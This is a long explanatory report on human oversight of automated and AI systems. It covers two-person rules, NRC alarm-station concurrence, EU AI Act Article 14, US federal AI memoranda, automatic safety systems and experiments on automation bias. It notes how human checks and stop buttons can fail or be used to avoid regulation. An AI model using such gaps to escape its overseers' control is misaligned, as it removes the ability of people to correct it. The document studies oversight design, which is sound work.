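In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate alone. A prompt launch normally also needs a command from a second launch centre. These requirements stop a single officer who panics or turns traitor from firing the missiles.

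The rule gives much less protection against an error that both people share. If a false warning led the president to issue a valid order, both officers would receive it and be expected to obey. The rule also does not apply to the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, although officers check that the order is authentic.

**Coded locks**, which the US military calls permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without entering the right code. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for US weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. Later models disable themselves after too many wrong attempts. The crew receives the code only with an authorised order, so a thief wouldn't have it, and neither would two crew members who conspired or who mistook an exercise message for a real order.

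A coded lock works only if its code is secret. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that for years the Air Force set the unlocking code for those missiles to eight zeros, and that the crews knew it. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the locks met the formal requirement but provided almost no control over the missiles.

### Two alarm stations at every plant

A US regulation applies the same principle to the security systems of nuclear power plants. *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (Code of Federal Regulations, title 10, section 73.55) binds the companies that hold reactor licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that issues the licences, inspects the plants and can penalise violations. Most of the present rule dates from the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements*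 (2009), which followed security orders in 2002 and 2003.

A plant has a fenced "protected area", and inside it are "vital areas" such as the reactor control room and the spent fuel pool. Sensors watch the boundary. When one of them detects something, the alarm and the video must appear in at least two alarm stations on the site. Paragraph (i) of the rule sets the main requirements for these stations:

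- At least one trained and qualified operator must staff each station at all times, with no other duties that would interfere with the work.
- No single act by the kind of attacker the plant must plan for may disable both stations. At least one has to remain able to assess alarms, direct the response and call for outside help.
- An operator must not be able to change the status of a detection point, or deactivate a lock or access control device at an entrance to a protected or vital area, without the "knowledge and concurrence" of the operator in the other station.
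- Both operators must know how each alarm was finally resolved, and the plant must record every alarm and its cause.

Suppose a fence sensor keeps raising false alarms, and the operator in the first station wants to switch it off until a technician can repair it. Her colleague in the second station must agree first. The plant must then provide equivalent protection for that stretch of fence, perhaps by posting a guard. If an intruder had bribed or threatened the first operator, somebody else would at least know about the request.

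The regulation doesn't specify how to enforce concurrence. A plant could build it into the software, so that the sensor stays on until both operators enter a command. The word "cannot" suggests that trusting operators to phone each other would not be enough, although the text is not explicit about this.

A true two-person rule applies only in some circumstances, such as when there is a credible threat. The plant must then keep people in vital areas within sight of one another. In an emergency, staff may suspend security measures if public health and safety immediately require it, but a licensed reactor operator must approve the suspension first. The regulations also require locks on vital-area emergency exits to let people out quickly, so the design has to keep attackers out without trapping staff.

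### Why this is a precedent

Section 73.55 is more relevant to AI-run security than any of the weapons rules because it already puts people in control of a system of sensors, alarms and doors. It is also binding, unlike the statement by Biden and Xi, and far more specific than section 1638.

The rule requires a second person to agree only when somebody wants to weaken the protection. Machines detect movement and sound the alarm without waiting for anyone, and a badge reader can open a door for an authorised worker. A reactor's automatic shutdown is consistent with this approach, since it moves the plant towards a safer state without needing approval. This selective requirement is much less burdensome than approval of every action, and rules for other security systems could take the same approach.

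The rule is still expensive to follow, because keeping two posts filled all week takes 336 hours of work, or more than eight full-time jobs at 40 hours each, before holidays and training. A reactor owner can afford that, but a small office could not. The rule's long use shows that plants can operate this way, but not how often the second operator has stopped a mistake. Two tired colleagues who trust each other may fail to challenge each other's mistakes.

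### Could software take an operator's place?

A plant owner could not lawfully replace an operator with software on its own initiative. The rule requires "at least one trained and qualified alarm station operator" in each station, and its training appendix includes requirements, such as a minimum age, that make sense only for people. Software may still filter camera images, rank alarms and suggest that a sensor is faulty, as long as the operators assess the alarms and start the response.

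The concurrence requirement may not cover software that switches off a sensor by itself, because it restricts what "an alarm station operator" can do. The drafters were evidently thinking of a dishonest or mistaken employee rather than a program that acts alone. An owner might argue that no operator had done anything, but this argument is weak because the rule also requires the plant to be able to detect intruders at all times.

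A plant owner can lawfully replace an operator if the NRC approves an alternative measure under paragraph (r). Before making the change, the owner must submit a technical analysis and demonstrate that the alternative meets the same objectives and protects the plant at least as well.

An application to put the same software in both stations should probably fail, because one flaw could produce the same wrong answer in both and one cyberattack might disable both. An application to put software in one station and a person in the other would be easier to defend. The NRC would then have to decide whether a program can have "knowledge" of a request and give "concurrence", or whether those words require a person's judgment.

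### The rule the NRC wants to change

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a major revision of its security rules in June 2026, under an executive order from President Trump to reduce unnecessary burdens. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would replace many detailed instructions with goals that each plant could meet in its own way. It would keep the central controls on the alarm stations but remove some of the supporting requirements.

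| Subject | Rule in July 2026 | Proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm stations | Two, with an operator in each at all times | Unchanged |
| Switching off sensors or locks | Other station must know and agree | Unchanged |
| Second station at newer plants | Same standard of protection as the central one | Requirement removed |
| Record of every alarm and its cause | Required in the alarm-station paragraph | Removed from that paragraph |
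| Armed responders on site | At least ten | Plant sets the number; with NRC approval it may rely entirely on police or other outside responders |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |

The drafters kept the concurrence rule even though they were looking for requirements to cut. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings.

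Some plants could avoid the staffing requirement entirely. A plant would be exempt from the rest of section 73.55 if its owner showed that the attackers it must plan for could not cause a release of radiation above set limits, even with no guards, alarms or operators to stop them. That is reasonable if the owner's analysis is right, since the operators would have little to protect, but it makes the analysis and the NRC's review of it much more important.

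The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the plan would let owners "dramatically weaken" their defences to save money. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, chairman Ho Nieh replies in effect that the old rules reflect past threats and technologies. The criticism seems fairer for the guards and drills than for the alarm stations, whose main safeguards would stay. But enforcement may also weaken. In April the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) approved a new inspection approach that uses about half the previous resources and assesses a plant's overall security instead of checking a list of separate requirements. Inspectors who no longer check each requirement may be less likely to test whether a single operator can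 switch off a sensor.

The NRC took public comments on the security proposal until 27 July. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency called a different measure, on reusing test data from government reactor projects, its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, so the security proposal was probably not yet final when the NRC completed that measure. If the NRC adopts the proposal, all applicants for new reactors could choose between section 73.55 and a more flexible rule, section 73.100, which is now open only to plants licensed under a framework the NRC issued in March 2026. Applicants that chose section 73.100 would not have to follow section 73.55's concurrence requirement.

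## What do the rules for critical infrastructure require?

Outside the nuclear industry, few rules require a person to control AI that runs critical infrastructure. The European Union has the most detailed rule, but it does not apply until December 2027. In the United States, a White House memorandum binds only federal agencies, and the main guidance for private operators is voluntary. Montana considered requiring an off switch for AI in infrastructure but ended up requiring only a written policy. Older safety engineering practice often calls for the opposite of human control. In many plants, the safety system has to act without waiting for anyone because people are too slow.

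### Which systems the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the text in Statewatch's *Annex I*, these include AI meant as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The list leaves out some essential services, such as food supply.

Most cases depend on the meaning of "safety component". *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, a part of the law's preamble reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, describes this as a component that directly protects the infrastructure itself, or the health and safety of people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Read literally, this definition includes an AI sensor that watches for dangerous water pressure. It might exclude software that decides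 how hard to run the pumps, because the network cannot work without it, even though that software could easily do more damage than the sensor.

The law's general definition avoids this by also covering a component whose failure would endanger people or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a German law firm's commentary, reads the Commission's draft guidelines as accepting either route. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page that accompanies the draft, gives examples:

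| High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- |
| Adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic | Analyses traffic flow without changing the lights |
| Measures pressure in drinking-water pipes | Predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicts the load on a digital network |
| Runs cameras, radar or drone controls that protect a site's perimeter | Steers a patrol robot that can detect faults in a heating plant but not act on them |

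The Commission treats software that looks for anomalies in electricity grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it "enriches" the decisions of a human operator who checks the anomalies. Both descriptions could easily fit the same product. The Commission also excludes software that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes under a person's supervision. It accepts that the software's errors could affect the grid's stability, but finds no direct link between the software and that harm.

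This reasoning relies heavily on the person who checks the output, but the duty to equip and train that person applies only to high-risk systems. A grid company could therefore keep its software out of the high-risk category by pointing to a human check, and it would never have to show under the high-risk rules that the check works.

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft would also narrow the category by requiring a system to meet several conditions at once, one of which is that the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity". A small town's waterworks might not be one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are neither final nor binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

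### A stop button and someone able to use it

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the requirement for human oversight. It falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
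- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Suppose a city buys an AI system to control its traffic lights. The provider might have to explain that the cameras work badly in fog, and let an engineer see what the system is doing and set the lights by hand. The system's stop procedure should leave the lights running on a fixed timetable rather than turn them off.

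The city is the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires the city to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The city must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that normal use presents a risk.

Article 14 does not require a human in the loop for infrastructure. The traffic system can change thousands of lights a day without approval, as long as somebody can step in. The law doesn't set a response time or a maximum number of junctions per engineer. It also assumes that a safe state exists, which is true of traffic lights but less obvious for an electricity grid.

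Providers and deployers that breach the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Regulators can also order a company to correct a system or take it off the market. Each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined, so a municipal water company might pay nothing. If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of finding out.

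The AI Act does not apply to AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs it. Article 14 therefore adds nothing to the rules on autonomous weapons. Software that balances power for both an air base and the neighbouring town would probably still be covered, because its purpose is not exclusively military.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

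Some systems may stay exempt for much longer, because a high-risk system already on the market before the deadline falls outside most of the rules unless its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarified this grace period, which now seems to apply if at least one unit of the same model was on the market in time. A private grid company could then install an older model in 2028 and run it unchanged for many years. This gap matters more for infrastructure than for recruitment software because infrastructure equipment often lasts for decades.

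### What US federal agencies have to do

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It binds federal departments and agencies, including independent regulators, but a private power company doesn't have to follow it. Intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk practices, and separate policy covers national security systems.

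The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect safety, rights, critical infrastructure or certain other interests. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used for safety-critical functions of infrastructure or to control access to government buildings.

If a federal agency used a machine-learning model to decide when to open a dam's spillway gates, for example, it would have to test the model first, have someone uninvolved review its risk assessment, train the operators and keep monitoring the results. It would also have to ensure human oversight and intervention "suitable for high-impact use cases". Where practicable, the model would need a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.

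The word "suitable" gives the agency a lot of discretion. According to a footnote, this is partly because an AI safety mechanism may have to act immediately to prevent harm, which would make waiting for approval impractical. The agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

M-25-21 handles human checks better than the Commission's draft. Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the duties by adding an approver. The agency might still argue that the AI was one input among several and not a "principal basis" for the decision. For uses that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, an official who concludes this must put it in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer.

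Agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and, as far as the law allows, publish a summary.

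The memorandum imposes no fines and gives the public no enforceable rights. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that was about a year old, and a later administration could replace it just as quickly.

### Voluntary advice for everyone else

Private operators got their most detailed advice in December 2025 from nine security agencies in seven countries, including CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) concentrates on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, which are programs that can decide on actions and start them without help. The document's definition of operational technology includes door controls and fire systems as well as pumps and valves.

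The guidance tells owners to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because AI may respond too slowly for industrial equipment with strict timing requirements and problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where AI changes a machine's control logic, the agencies recommend using safety limits, readings from other sensors or changes of state to determine when a person steps in. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because these models can generate plausible but false information.

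Much of the advice concerns how to handle AI failures. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to traditional automation or manual control. Owners should set minimum performance levels in advance, and the plant should go back to its non-AI system if the AI falls below them. Staff should practise running the equipment by hand and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the vibration of a machine. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users, so that investigators can tell whether the AI or a person changed a setting.

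A water company might want AI to adjust its chlorine pumps. Under a cautious reading of the guidance, the AI would first recommend doses and an operator would enter them. If the company later connected the AI to the pumps, it would add an upper limit, a separate chlorine sensor and a tested way to switch back to the old controller.

The document imposes no requirements, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule. The document could still matter if a customer, insurer or regulator adopted parts of it.

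### Electricity already has binding rules

Companies that operate the US high-voltage grid must follow reliability standards. An industry body called NERC writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and enforces them. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards mostly don't cover local distribution networks.

Some of these standards require people, though none was written for AI. Control rooms that run the grid in real time must have certified system operators at their desks, and the operators of the transmission network must have authority to approve planned outages of their monitoring and control equipment. The second requirement resembles the nuclear rule on switching off a sensor, because it prevents maintenance staff from disabling the equipment operators use to monitor the grid without the operators' agreement.

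The standards require automatic action as well, mainly where people would have too little time to act. When a large power station fails, the frequency of the alternating current drops across the whole grid. If it drops too far, other power stations disconnect to protect themselves and the grid may collapse. Relays therefore cut off blocks of customers at preset frequencies, usually within a second. Operators also need plans to cut off customers by hand in emergencies that develop more slowly.

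These standards don't specify how much an AI system may do in the control room. A certified operator has to be there but doesn't have to approve every adjustment. An AI that moved power between lines all day while one operator watched might comply, if the company also met the separate cybersecurity rules and kept the grid within its limits.

### How Montana's off switch became a document

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is the closest of these American rules to a general duty, because it covers private and public users of AI in several kinds of infrastructure, such as refineries and power plants. But the act is mainly meant to limit regulation. If a state or local government restricts the lawful private use of computers in a way that infringes on property or free expression, the restriction must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The infrastructure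 section is an exception to that aim, and the legislature weakened it considerably before Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on 16 April 2025.

The Montana Legislature's original bill included a real duty of human control. The differences are large:

| Subject | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching off the AI | Deployer must be able to disable its control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No duty |
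| Running without AI | Deployer must have a fallback and a plan to keep the facility operating under control | No specific duty |
| Risk policy | Deployer must put it into practice, review it every year and test it | Deployer must develop a reasonable policy *after* deploying the AI, considering a recognised framework |
| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that controls a facility wholly or partly | Only AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one; not cybersecurity tools or firewalls |

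Under the first version, engineers at a power company that lets AI run a generating plant would have had to show that they could take back control and keep the plant running. Under the act, the company can switch on the AI before it writes a policy, and a plan it has already prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. The act does not define "consequential decision", so the company might even argue that adjusting a turbine isn't one.

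An amended text from the Montana Legislature shows that lawmakers removed the off-switch requirement and added the narrower definition of AI in the same revision. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* says that this "softened" the rules, which understates the change. The bill's short title on Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still mentions "requiring shutdowns", so a reader who sees only the title would wrongly think the requirement remains.

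Neither version contained a penalty. Even the first would have been hard to enforce, because "reasonable" could mean seconds for a gas valve and hours for a water tank, but an inspector could at least have asked the company to demonstrate a shutdown. The original bill also listed the ability to shut AI down as an example of a compelling public interest. The act replaced that example with developing a risk policy. The list is open-ended, so a Montana city could still try to require an off switch, but it can no longer use its best argument from the text.

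### Why safety systems act without asking

Engineers have required automatic protection in dangerous plants since long before anyone proposed using modern AI in them. Their main general standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants such as refineries. These standards require engineers to work out how much each danger needs to be reduced and then to show that the protection achieves that reduction, which a person often cannot do.

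The usual solution is a **safety instrumented system**, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches used only to prevent a particular accident. For example, the ordinary control system for a petrol tank filled from a pipeline reads a gauge and closes the inlet valve when the tank is full. If the gauge sticks, the valve stays open and the petrol keeps rising.

1. Engineers have already calculated that the tank would overflow four minutes after the petrol passed a "high" mark. The safety system must detect the problem and close the valve well within that time.
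2. A separate sensor at the high mark detects the petrol. It shares nothing with the stuck gauge. Where one sensor is not reliable enough, engineers may fit three and act when any two agree, so that a single broken sensor can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one.
3. A small controller with a fixed program checks whether the signal has crossed its limit. It does not estimate or learn anything.
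4. The controller cuts the power to a second inlet valve, and a spring closes it. A power failure or a broken wire would have the same effect.
5. The valve stays shut until a person has found the cause and resets the system.

Engineers grade safety systems by how likely they are to fail when needed. At safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1), the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each of the three higher levels is ten times stricter. If a single device develops hidden faults at a rate of λ a year and staff test it fully every T years, its average chance of failing when needed is roughly λT/2. With one hidden fault every 100 years and annual tests, that chance is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.005, which meets SIL 2. If the ordinary controls would let a tank overflow once in ten years, this safety system reduces that to about once in 2,000 years.

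An operator who responds to an alarm can also count as protection. But analysts commonly assume that an operator reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most, and only with enough time to notice the alarm, understand it and act. In this example, an operator would reduce overflows to about one per century, and four minutes might be too short to assume even that reduction.

People remain essential to the system, though mostly before an emergency. If staff tested the device only once every ten years, its chance of failure would rise to about 0.05, and the tank would overflow about once in 200 years. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a gauge stuck, and the independent switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. Staff had not fitted the padlock that held the switch's test lever in position, because they did not know the switch needed it. Petrol poured out of the tank and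 exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

A person also has to control changes to the safety system. Automatic protection can act without a person's approval, but it is much safer if a person has to approve any change to it. In 2017 attackers put malicious software into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A physical key on the controllers could have blocked new programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them. The plant shut down, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake.

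### Why a reactor does not wait for its operators

US design criteria require a nuclear reactor's protection system to start automatically. In a common type of reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. If temperature, pressure or another measurement crosses a limit, circuit breakers cut the power to the magnets. The rods then fall into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. A power failure has the same effect. Operators can also start a shutdown by hand.

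Operators should not be able to cancel a reactor's protective action halfway. Once the action has started, the system has to complete it, and only a deliberate step by an operator can then return the equipment to normal. This is almost the reverse of the stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act, which is based on the assumption that interrupting the machine is the cautious thing to do. Interrupting a reactor's protection system could cause the accident it is meant to prevent.

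Designers also show that the reactor would survive the first part of an accident without help from its staff, which engineers call giving "no credit" for early operator action. This period is often between 10 and 30 minutes, and some newer designs extend it to 72 hours by relying on gravity and natural circulation for cooling. Operators may still act during that time, but the analysis doesn't depend on it because they may be facing hundreds of alarms and could misunderstand what is happening. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

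Shutting down a reactor is not enough to make it safe. A reactor that has just shut down still produces about 6 per cent of its full heat, which must be removed. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 shut down automatically after the earthquake, as intended. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and three cores melted.

### When a machine should act alone

Automatic safety systems don't need a person's approval because engineers can test the condition that triggers them, each system has only one thing to do, and the plant ends up in a state already known to be safe. The petrol valve meets all three criteria, and so does a reactor shutdown as long as the cooling works.

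A machine-learning system that ran a regional electricity grid would meet none of these conditions. It might respond to combinations of thousands of readings that no tester had tried, and choose among a huge number of switching actions. It would also have no single safe state to return to. Switching off a region's power would stop the AI from overloading a line, but it could also kill patients who depend on ventilators at home. The success of automatic shutdowns therefore does little to justify letting this kind of AI act alone.

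Some existing rules treat AI differently from traditional automation. The CISA guidance treats traditional automation as a fallback when AI fails. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in software at SIL 2 and above. The Office of Management and Budget's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, and Montana's act covers only machine learning.

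Whether a system has learned its behaviour is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is to let it act without human approval. A learned camera system might stop a conveyor belt whenever it saw a hand near the blades. Stopping the belt is nearly always safe, so making the system wait for approval would make no sense. The main danger is that it might miss a hand, which a conventional light barrier could guard against. In the north-eastern blackout of August 2003, by contrast, simple protective relays with no learned behaviour disconnected heavily loaded transmission lines. This moved the load to other lines, and more relays tripped. Each relay left its own line in a safe state, but together they helped to cut off power to about 50 million people.

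A practical arrangement is to let a learned system work within limits that a simpler one enforces. In the water company's case, the AI could vary the chlorine dose within a range the engineers had chosen. A conventional controller would block any dose outside that range and take over if the AI stopped responding. An engineer would have to approve any change to the range, but nobody would have to approve each adjustment within it. This works because chemists can state a safe range for chlorine. No such range exists for deciding which neighbourhoods lose power in a shortage, so a person's approval matters more there, provided there is time to get it.

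## Do human controllers prevent errors?

To prevent an accident, a person supervising a machine must notice its mistake in time and avoid adding a new one. Accident inquiries and experiments suggest that people do this unreliably. They miss many errors, especially when the machine is usually right, and sometimes overrule it when it is correct. Their success depends heavily on how much time, skill and independent information they have.

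### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which gathers radar and other data for the crew, correctly recorded that the Airbus was climbing and that its transponder was sending a civilian code. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Rogers had only a few minutes to decide whether to fire.

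The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. It blamed the false reports on stress, fixation on the task and the fact that people who expected an attack had unconsciously distorted the data. An operator had also picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The large displays made the mistake easier because they did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work that out by comparing altitude readings.

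*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. That overstates what Aegis did. It supplied data from which the crew could have identified an airliner, but they had to draw that conclusion themselves.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, made the opposite mistake. One battery destroyed a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. Patriot missiles later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

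Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

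The system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's later account, officers ordered the launchers readied without realising that, in automatic mode, this would let the system fire. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the two accidents to combined human and machine failures, made easier by a practice of defaulting to automated settings.

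The Patriot crews' trust would have made more sense in a heavy missile attack. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, pointed out that coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties in Iraq, while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. A system that misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that knew only that the system was "99.99 per cent accurate" would trust those alarms far too much.

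Telling crews to trust the machine might have saved the passengers on Flight 655, but the same instruction contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. A rule that puts a person in charge therefore needs to include some way for that person to tell whether the machine is right.

### Soldiers, civilians and pictures of aircraft

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to follow a machine's bad advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Experiments can measure how often people make some of these mistakes.

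Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds, with some features hidden, and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then saw advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

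Participants switched in 23 per cent of cases where they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

But some people who switched were correcting their own mistakes after receiving good advice, so not every switch was an error. Participants also got only 2.65 of five practice questions right on average, barely better than guessing between two options, and taking advice is often sensible for someone who can't do a task. The study is therefore better evidence about who listens to AI than about how many errors this causes.

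Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer for themselves, and only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer:

| Result | Public | Cadets |
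| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

These percentages cover trials with both good and bad advice. The adjusted estimate is that 18 per cent of the public and 8 per cent of the cadets would follow the AI when it was wrong. Both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, although this may reflect confidence in their first answer rather than distrust of AI.

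The cadets' military and AI training may explain why they did better, but the comparison can't establish that. They volunteered for the study three years after the public survey, and AI was much more familiar by then. They were also better at recognising aircraft to begin with, scoring 77 per cent when practising against the public's 52 per cent, though the adjusted estimates allow for this. And they were students answering questions on a screen, so their results may not apply to officers deciding whether to kill someone. Horowitz, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, co-wrote both studies.

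Neither experiment tested whether participants would notice a problem when the machine gave no advice. Missing such a problem may matter more for a supervisor monitoring a system that rarely prompts them for input.

### Professionals and current AI

Doctors know the task, so they should be better than members of the public at catching an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training on AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers.

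Doctors who received the flawed answers scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. They had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, but this evidently didn't fully protect them. The result is discouraging for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on overseers staying aware of automation bias. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

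*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, found a partial remedy. Some doctors saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on the combined judgments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small.

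Long experience also helps, but only partly. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 per cent when the suggestion was correct to 46 per cent when it was wrong, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so these figures don't predict how often hospital patients receive a wrong result.

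Supervising an AI agent is different because the agent completes a whole piece of work, which the person then has to judge. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write small programs with a coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions.

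Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. When they missed one, they were usually sure of their work, rating their confidence four or five out of five in 79 per cent of the misses that had a rating. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so five more minutes of checking might not have been enough. The success rate also rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen their results. But the effect of a warning may fade quickly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one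 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The sample was small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a simple task, reviewing labels that AI had suggested for data. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra work. An approval screen that requires one click to approve but a completed form to reject could therefore encourage mistakes.

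These studies may exaggerate the problem. Of the studies that *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not. The studies that tested experts on tasks from their own jobs found little or none. Many of the others paid online workers to make judgments in which they had no stake. But the mammogram study shows that experts are not always resistant. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that the field still relies heavily on artificial tasks. Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment with serving officers using a real targeting system.

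### Lavender and the 20-second check

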